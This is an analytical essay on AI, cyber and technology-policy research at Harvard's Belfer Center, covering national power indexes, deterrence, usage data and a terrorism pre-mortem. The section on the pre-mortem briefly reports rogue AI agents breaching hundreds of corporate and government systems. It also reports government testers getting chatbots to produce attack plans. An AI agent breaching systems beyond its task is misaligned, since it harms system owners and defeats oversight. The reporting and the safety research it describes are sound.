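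Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020), in *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, objected to the common habit of equating cyber power with the ability to attack. They listed seven objectives that governments pursue by cyber means: watching domestic groups, defending their own networks, controlling information, gathering foreign intelligence, helping their industries, disabling an enemy's infrastructure, and shaping international norms and technical standards. For each objective they scored 30 countries on capability and on intent. Capability came from 27 indicators, such as military staffing, infection rates and patents. They rescaled each indicator so that the worst country got 0 and the best got 1, and averaged those that bore on the objective. They judged intent from national strategies, official rhetoric and attacks that others had attributed to the country. Then they multiplied:

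*score for an objective = average capability × intent*

The overall score gives the results for the seven objectives equal weight. A country with a capability of 60 out of 100 gets 60 for an objective if it has full intent, and 18 if its intent is 0.3. The United States came first, followed by China, Britain, Russia and the Netherlands.

Multiplying capability by intent makes sense in principle, because a country that never uses a capability gets little power from it, but intent is very hard to measure from public documents. Brazil had more offensive capability than Iran by the index's measure, yet it tied for last place on offense with twelve other countries because the team had found no sign of intent. Russia ranked first for offensive capability but third for offense overall, behind the United States and Britain. Spain was fifth, ahead of Israel. Governments that publish their plans score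 better on such a measure than those that act quietly. Voo and colleagues acknowledged this and suspected that they had badly underrated Israel.

They also reported that weighting all the capabilities equally did not substantially change the ranking. This is hard to reconcile with their separate ranking by capability alone, in which South Korea was sixth instead of sixteenth, Singapore seventh instead of eighteenth, and Russia tenth instead of fourth. Other indexes differed more from Harvard's. Lithuania came fourth in the International Telecommunication Union's 2018 index, which measures commitment to cybersecurity, and close to last in Harvard's.

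The index gave countries higher scores for surveillance and control of information if their internet was less free. The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (2022) emphasized that the ranking made no judgment about how states used their power. That edition added an eighth objective, making money through cyber means. Sivesind (2022) reported that Russia had overtaken Britain for third place and Australia had risen from tenth to fifth. Iran rose from 23rd to tenth. National power rarely changes so much in two years, so most of the movement probably came from new evidence and a revised method. The center warned readers not to take a lower rank as a sign of absolute decline. S&P Global (2022) called the index biennial, but no 2024 edition seems to have appeared.

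### Ranking technological powers

In June 2025 the Defense program, which Rosenbach directs, published a broader index, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025). It compares 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. Each sector is divided into pillars, which for AI include private funding, research talent, computing power, data and the accuracy of a country's best models. As in the cyber index, the team rescaled the data so that the best country sets the top of the scale. They then combined the weighted pillars into a sector score out of 100, and the weighted sectors into a total.

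To set the sector weights, they rated each sector from one to five on six criteria, including its economic contribution, its military uses and the fragility of its supply chain. Semiconductors got the most weight and quantum technology the least. The United States scored 84.3 and China 65.6. Rosenbach and colleagues put Europe at roughly half the American total and two-thirds of the Chinese one, which would be 42 to 44 points. Pearls and Irritations' *As Nobel laureates show, the US can’t take tech lead over China*, a reprint of a newspaper column, gives the number of points that each sector contributed. Dividing those points by the weights gives approximate sector scores:

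| Sector | Weight | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 35% | 75 | 63 | 12 |
| AI | 25% | 91 | 58 | 33 |
| Biotechnology | 20% | 86 | 84 | 2 |
| Space | 15% | 92 | 56 | 36 |
| Quantum | 5% | 84 | 76 | 8 |
| Total | 100% | 84.3 | 65.6 | 18.7 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from AI to biotechnology would take 9.1 points from the American total for AI and add 8.6 for biotechnology, bringing it to 83.8. China's total would lose 5.8 points and gain 8.4, bringing it to 68.2. The gap would narrow from 18.7 points to 15.6. With equal weights for all five sectors, it would be about 18. No set of sector weights can put China first, because the United States leads in every sector. The common criticism that composite indexes use arbitrary weights therefore does little to undermine this index's main result.

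The choice of indicators is a bigger problem. Rosenbach and colleagues measured computing power by the number of supercomputers on a public list, and admitted that this misses much of the computing used for AI. China has largely stopped reporting its newest machines to the list, and many companies never enter their AI data centers. The index measures a country's data by its internet users and broadband connections. It measures regulation that fosters innovation by the number of AI laws a country has passed, so even laws banning AI would raise a country's score. Where figures were missing, the team estimated them from variables such as population and GDP, which pulls the scores of poorly documented countries toward what their size and wealth would predict.

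The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's 2025 tracker, which counts the most-cited research, puts China ahead in 66 of 74 technologies, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI’s 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). The Harvard team also used the institute's data, but combined it with data on money, factories and finished products, where the United States is stronger. Both results can be right, since research is an early sign of strength and many good papers never lead to a product. García Herrero's *Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* looked at patents for previously unpatented ideas and found the United States ahead in AI, with China close behind and the European Union third.

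Europe's score depends heavily on which countries are included. The index combines seven, including Turkey and Britain. *US, China and Europe*, Rosenbach and Giannone's summary of the same results for an Italian newspaper, leaves out Turkey. Neither list includes Switzerland, though the 2025 report names the Swiss company Novartis as one of Europe's biotechnology giants.

Rosenbach and colleagues said the ranking was not conclusive and built a website where users can change the weights. The accompanying text discusses the advances of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, but the scores largely miss them because most of the data came from 2023. In March 2026 the center's website still carried the June 2025 edition.

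### Allison on the race with China

Allison runs the center's Avoiding Great Power War Project and is best known for "Thucydides's Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, applied the idea to AI. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in both commercial and military AI. China had more people producing data, fewer limits on using it, a government determined to lead, and many more science graduates. The main American advantages were in chips and in attracting the best researchers from around the world. Allison and Schmidt thought the United States could lose its lead if it did not take the competition more seriously. Schmidt had large investments in technology and stood to gain from more generous government funding, which is a reason to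 check the argument, though not to dismiss it.

*The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 5G networks, quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. It concluded that China already led in some of these fields and, on current trends, would overtake the United States in others within ten years. China had largely taken the lead in 5G and green energy by the time the paper appeared, while the conclusions about the other fields were forecasts for the period to 2031.

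So far the paper looks too pessimistic about AI. In late 2026 the strongest models still come from American companies, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, though Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. "Peer competitor" describes China's position fairly, but "beating" overstates it. Allison and Schmidt were writing before the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and a forecast can turn out wrong because a government acted on the warning. It is hard to tell how much of the American lead comes from those controls.

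Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objected to how such comparisons measure technological strength. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he argued that inventing a technology matters less in the long run than spreading it throughout the economy, much as Lewis Branscomb had argued at STPP thirty years earlier. Observers who looked only at inventions overrated the Soviet Union after World War II and underrated the United States in the late nineteenth century. Ding found that China did much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. This is a serious problem for Allison's method, because papers, patents and graduates all measure invention or the capacity for it. However, cheap downloadable AI models could narrow China's deficit, because an ordinary firm can adopt one without building its own.

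In October 2023, a few weeks before Henry Kissinger died, he and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the United States and China, the two AI superpowers, had to limit the most dangerous uses of AI together, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, since companies lead in AI and software spreads much more easily than uranium. They also thought there was less time because AI was developing so quickly. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss limits in private and experts from both countries to meet regularly afterwards. They thought an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants might come later.

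Biden and Xi agreed to talks when they met that November. Officials held one formal session in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by doing so. Skeptics doubt that a stricter agreement could work, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a model can do. Inspectors might be able to watch the large data centers that train the most advanced models, but this would not help with copies that already exist. Allison also advises both staying ahead of China and seeking limits with it, but trying to stay ahead gives Beijing a reason to suspect that any proposed limit is meant to keep it behind.

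### Deterrence and judgment

Joseph Nye, a former dean of the Kennedy School who was active at the Belfer Center until his death in May 2025, thought that nuclear weapons were a misleading model for cyber conflict. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, but in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Nye argued that deterring hackers is more like deterring crime, which governments can reduce but never stop. He described four means of deterrence. A government can threaten punishment, which need not be another cyberattack, or deny attackers success through good defenses. A state may also hold back because an attack would hurt an economy it depends on, which Nye called entanglement, or because violating norms would damage its reputation more than the attack would benefit it.

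The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi not to steal trade secrets for companies shows how the means can combine. Washington had threatened sanctions, Xi wanted a smooth state visit, and Chinese thefts fell for a while. Two years later, entanglement and norms failed to stop Russia from releasing NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Nye never claimed that these means would stop every state, and thought they would work better on China than on North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose. His theory is a good list of what might restrain an attacker, but it doesn't help much in predicting which means will work in a particular case.

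Nye's main worry about AI was how fast it was developing. In his 2024 newspaper column *AI and National Security*, he warned that technology was moving faster than policy and diplomacy, and that policymakers had to pick up their pace. He had earlier pointed out that governments took about two decades after Hiroshima to reach their first nuclear arms control agreements.

Nye's article on deterrence appeared in *International Security*, a peer-reviewed journal that the Belfer Center edits and MIT Press publishes. According to the Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities*, the journal had the highest impact factor in its field in 2025. Impact factor measures how often other scholars cite a journal's articles. Many of the journal's authors work outside the center, so not all of its articles are the center's own research. Two of these outside authors, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, wrote *Prediction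 and Judgment* (2022), which challenges the common expectation that AI will replace people in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay take the economist's view that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which includes recognizing what is in a picture. A decision also requires data and judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. An army can automate a task such as scheduling repairs because it has plenty of data and knows what it wants, but it has neither advantage when deciding whether to start a war. Automation is premature when the goal is clear but the data are poor, and people and machines have to work together when the data are good but the goal is disputed. Machine prediction therefore makes good data and human judgment more valuable, and enemies will attack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make many wars longer and more confusing, contrary to the popular picture of robots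 fighting at machine speed.

They limited the argument to the narrow AI systems of the time, and language models have since made the boundary less clear. A model can now draft a commander's options and a case for one of them, which looks a lot like judgment. The commander still has to decide what the war is for, and may not notice that the model's advice already depends on an assumption about the war's purpose.

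## AI governance at the Belfer Center since 2022

After Carter died and TAPP faded, three other units took over most of the Belfer Center's work on AI. The Emerging Technology program, which J. Michael McQuade directs, trains fellows and studies diplomacy and biosecurity. The Defense program compares countries' technological strength. The TAIGR Lab, the newest of the three, studies how AI systems behave and how people use them. STPP, the oldest of the center's technology programs, has concentrated on energy.

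### Energy, fellowships and biosecurity

STPP's recent public events have dealt with renewable power, the electric grid and climate finance. Its co-director Daniel Schrag and Michael Skelly, a clean energy entrepreneur, planned a four-part reading group on carbon-free energy and the American grid, according to the Belfer Center. These subjects now matter more to AI because data centers need so much electricity. *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), MINT Research's digest of news and research, reports that 75 percent of registered voters in an August 2026 poll opposed a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. It also reports that Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to its grid. STPP's faculty are well placed to contribute to the dispute over data centers.

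McQuade is a physicist who ran research at United Technologies and later at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy*, the program offers fellowships to young scholars and to experienced officials and researchers, and is recruiting its first Nova Fellows, who are senior technologists from private companies. Governments need such people, as Holdren's council said in 2016. But a fellow who owns shares in an AI company, or hopes to return to one, has a stake in the rules the fellowship is meant to improve.

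The program's research covers AI and statecraft, biotechnology, and space. Its Move37 project makes AI tools for negotiators. The name presumably refers to the surprising 37th move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Diplomacy is harder for AI than Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. A model may help a negotiator predict what the other side will accept, but the government still has to decide what it wants, which is the part of a decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

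The program also has a biosecurity initiative, IB3. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, led a report on what happens as biology, AI and engineering converge. It recommends "deterrence by resilience", which means giving an enemy less reason to cause an outbreak by being able to withstand one and recover quickly. This is close to what Joseph Nye called deterrence by denial, and it too works only on an enemy who weighs gains against costs. Resilience would still be worth paying for, because it also helps against accidents and natural epidemics.

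The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, the Defense program's main contribution on AI, is little help to a regulator who needs to know whether a particular model is safe or how people use it.

### Tools for regulators

The TAIGR Lab aims to evaluate what AI can do, study its effects and find out which rules work, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and assistant professor at the Kennedy School, leads the lab with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford.

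*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Ben Bucknall, Casper and colleagues, had already defined the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, help officials judge whether a proposed rule would work, and provide the means to enforce it. For example, if a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, somebody has to design a test that measures those abilities, give the testers enough access to run it, and confirm that the tested model is the one customers get.

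*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors who can only type questions into a model will miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings and training records. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) checked 24 common AI tests against 46 good practices and found that most did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant.

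This is science for policy in Harvey Brooks's sense, and it raises his old difficulty about goals. A government can use a better test to measure how often a model gives dangerous help, but the test can't determine what rate is acceptable. The field's usefulness also depends on the law, because a developer can refuse to let auditors look inside a model unless someone has the legal power to require it.

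### The AI Observatory

AI companies know far more than anyone else about how people use chatbots, and they choose what to publish. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), Reuel complained that no independent source could corroborate the companies' reports. Reuel and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, led the AI Observatory, a project meant to provide such a source. The TAIGR Lab lists it among its own work, but the team came from MIT, Stanford, the Data Provenance Initiative and other institutions, so the project is only partly Harvard's.

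The team combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. These contained 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. The conversations had 85,633 turns in total, each a user's message and the model's reply. The team labeled the conversations for 145 features, such as what the user wanted, the subject, and whether the subject was sensitive. It published the labels without the conversations, so anyone checking a label needs the original datasets.

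The most widely reported result concerns Anthropic, whose Economic Index describes how people use its Claude models, mainly for work. Anthropic's method of selecting conversations would have removed 48 percent of the team's own collection, or nearly 11,800 conversations. These conversations tended to be more personal. According to MINT Research, health and relationships came up in 44.2 percent of them, compared with 31.2 percent in Anthropic's analysis, and sexual content came up in 16.7 percent, compared with 2.4 percent.

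The team tested only one company's method, which was designed to answer economic questions, and the companies have published a good deal about personal use. The Belfer Center's description of this as a finding that company usage reports skew toward work is therefore too broad. Anthropic classified only 46 percent of consumer use as work in its January 2026 report. OpenAI reported in 2025 that more than 70 percent of consumer messages were unrelated to work, a figure that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites. Anthropic's classifier can also detect personal use. Researchers applied it to ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) and found that personal use dominated in all four countries.

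A narrower conclusion is more convincing. An economist studying jobs can reasonably rely on Anthropic's selection, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI companions cannot, because the method leaves out many of the conversations most relevant to that decision. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions, which is a fair explanation but also why outsiders need their own data.

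The 48 percent figure would be different for another sample. People may be reluctant to donate embarrassing chats, so the Observatory could understate personal use. But it could also overstate it, because some of its sources are websites where people try out or compare chatbots, and these attract idle questions. Nobody knows which error is larger. A week later, Anthropic similarly said in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that public datasets skew toward more casual use. The company has an interest in saying so, though it is probably right.

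The comparisons between companies need even more care. Misinformation was concentrated in conversations with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, but one of the seven datasets consists of Grok chats that people had shared, and people may be more likely to share political arguments than everyday requests. The team also found that conversations in one dataset, WildChat, grew longer and contained more small talk over the period, and interpreted this as a sign of growing companionship. That may be right, but the models had also changed, and the site's users may have too.

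Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from Americans who had agreed to share them, about 140 times as many as the Observatory has. Health was the most common subject, ahead of work. The Observatory's main advantage is that it applies the same labels to many companies' products, whereas the Rutgers panel covers only ChatGPT.

Access to the companies' own records would be better than either. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude's use, but Anthropic's staff collected the data. The policy analyst Anton Leicht has proposed a stronger arrangement, requiring AI developers to share detailed usage data with government statistical agencies. These agencies already handle confidential tax and health records, so they could probably handle usage data without exposing anyone's conversations.

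### The pre-mortem on terrorism

In October 2026 the TAIGR Lab presented its flagship Belfer Center report, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine something has already gone wrong and work out what led to it. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the team hoped to help prevent an attack or, failing that, to make the debate afterwards better informed so that there would not be another.

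Pazzanese's article begins with AI "running amok" and the disclosure that rogue agents from several leading companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. The report instead addresses people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and Casper said the breaches had not prompted it. The distinction matters for policy because refusing dangerous requests does not stop an agent from misbehaving while it carries out a harmless one.

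Casper defined a major terrorist attack for Pazzanese as one that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Casper and colleagues took these numbers from laws on advanced AI, and California's 2025 law uses the same ones. They make the size of an attack fairly easy to judge, but it is much harder to judge whether AI "enabled" it. For example, Indian prosecutors reportedly say that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT, and it is hard to tell what difference ChatGPT made.

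Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight one. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block accounts and improve its filters. Once it releases the weights, others can strip out the safeguards, and the company cannot take the copies back. The leading closed services have serious gaps too. On November 18 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for attacks when its staff asked.

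Every model is either open or closed, though, so the claim rules out only an attack using a well-safeguarded closed model. After an attack, almost any model that helped will look poorly safeguarded, so a fair test would require somebody to rate the main models' safeguards beforehand.

The report closes with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions, which it describes as falsifiable, about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Writing predictions down is good practice, because commentators tend to find a disaster obvious afterward. But these predictions are about what an attack would look like, so only an attack can test them. If none occurs, nobody will be able to tell whether the danger was exaggerated or the warnings worked.

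Much of the report is about mistakes that developers, governments and distributors, such as websites that host models for download, might make at different stages of a model's life. The report urges companies and governments to act before the first attack, arguing that choices being made now will largely determine whether it happens. One such choice might be to filter training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier paper, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data used to train small open-weight models. The models stayed good at other tasks, and further training did not easily restore the missing knowledge. They could still use such information if someone supplied it, so filtering reduces the risk without eliminating it. Filtering gives governments an option between banning open-weight models and accepting whatever companies release.

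The nine predictions leave out ordinary guns and bombs. A former official or analyst might start with those weapons, since they accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to take conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire people who understand terrorism. The plans that government investigators obtained included bombings and strikes on the electric grid. Such an attack could easily pass the report's threshold and still fall outside its predictions.

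### Whether terrorists will change gradually

Many specialists in terrorism expect less dramatic change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that AI will mostly strengthen existing trends. Terrorist groups are usually short of money and skilled people, and a failed experiment can expose the whole group, so they prefer methods they know will work. AI should help them most with propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine planning. Byman and Subrahmanian expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, and they point out that governments will use AI as well.

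Their strongest argument is that AI cannot supply the materials, practical experience and nerve an attacker needs. Many plots fail for lack of these. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had numerous scientists and engineers but only limited success with biological weapons. How much AI changes therefore depends on what has been holding attackers back. A good model could make a large difference if they lacked knowledge, but the difference will be small for some time if they lacked equipment and organization.

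The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* similarly concludes that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. It gives the CSIS brief less independent support than it seems to, because Byman and Subrahmanian quote it in making their own case.

Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, has since offered evidence that some uses are no longer hypothetical. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Juelich in interviews in 2025 and 2026 that the group had begun using AI years earlier. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) argues that the group now uses AI in combat as well as in its daily operations. Byman, who edited the article, wrote in an introductory note that terrorist groups were turning to AI "for far more than propaganda".

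Former fighters may exaggerate or misremember, and outsiders can rarely check what they say. Even if accurate, their accounts fit the gradual view quite well, because they describe an established group getting better at the kind of war it was already fighting. They show that terrorists adopt AI sooner than a reader of the CSIS brief might expect, but they are not evidence that a small group is close to a catastrophic biological attack.

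The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Byman and Subrahmanian mostly describe the typical group, while Casper and colleagues worry about the rare exception. The CSIS brief acknowledges that cults and people who simply want mass death may not share the usual group's caution, and that a small chance of catastrophe justifies vigilance. It recommends that AI companies have some obligation to install safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and that an independent body test them. A government could adopt this recommendation without first settling how quickly terrorism will change.

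### Harvard's other technology groups

The Belfer Center's work on AI mainly addresses what governments should do about security and international competition. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which began at Harvard Law School in the 1990s, focuses more on law, online platforms and their users' rights. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, is Berkman Klein's best-known work on AI. It compares 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other groups and identifies eight themes that most of them share. The two centers' work overlaps. Bruce Schneier has held fellowships at both, and the AI Observatory would have suited Berkman Klein just as well.

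At the Kennedy School, the Ash Center studies AI's effects on democracy, and the Shorenstein Center studies its effects on news and public debate. Harvard's Kempner Institute does basic research on natural and artificial intelligence, which the Belfer Center does not. Until the TAIGR Lab opened, the Belfer Center's AI work came mostly from former officials, political scientists and fellows, who were good at explaining what a technology meant for a minister or a general but seldom ran experiments on it. Casper's appointment as an assistant professor gives the Kennedy School someone who can both run experiments and explain what a technology means for policymakers.

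### Money and independence

The Belfer family's fortune came from oil. Robert Belfer's father founded Belco Petroleum, which became part of Enron after a 1983 merger with another company, and Robert Belfer was on Enron's board when it collapsed in 2001. The family endowed the center in the 1990s and added $15 million in 2016. An endowment protects researchers better than annual grants do, because the donor cannot threaten to stop paying. STPP has had the same protection since IBM endowed it.

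Technology companies have also paid for particular projects. In July 2017 Facebook announced that it would give an initial $500,000 to the Defending Digital Democracy Project. The project was about to advise governments and campaigns on dealing with foreign interference, and Russian agents had used Facebook to reach American voters in 2016. The project's advice about passwords and encryption was sound regardless of who paid for it, but Facebook's funding made the project less suited to judge what social media companies should have done.

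Criticism of the center's donors has focused on oil and gas. In 2021 the student campaign Fossil Fuel Divest Harvard published *Beyond the Endowment*, a report on fossil-fuel companies' ties to research at Harvard, including at the Belfer Center. That September, Harvard's president said the university did not intend to make new investments in fossil fuels. This met the campaign's main demand about the endowment but left companies free to sponsor research.

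A tie to a donor does not prove that the donor changed anyone's conclusions, but there is some evidence that funding and conclusions are correlated. In *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp examined 1,706 reports from university energy centers and found that centers with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favorably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Companies may simply fund researchers who already agree with them, but readers who rely on the research still have reason to want to know who funded it.

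The Emerging Technology program's web page describes its fellowships and research but does not name a donor or give a budget, so readers cannot tell how much of the money comes from companies or investors with a stake in AI policy. The CSIS brief on terrorism ends with a note that general support paid for it and that it had no direct sponsor. Adding a similar note to every Belfer Center paper about AI, and listing the authors' financial interests there, would take almost no effort.
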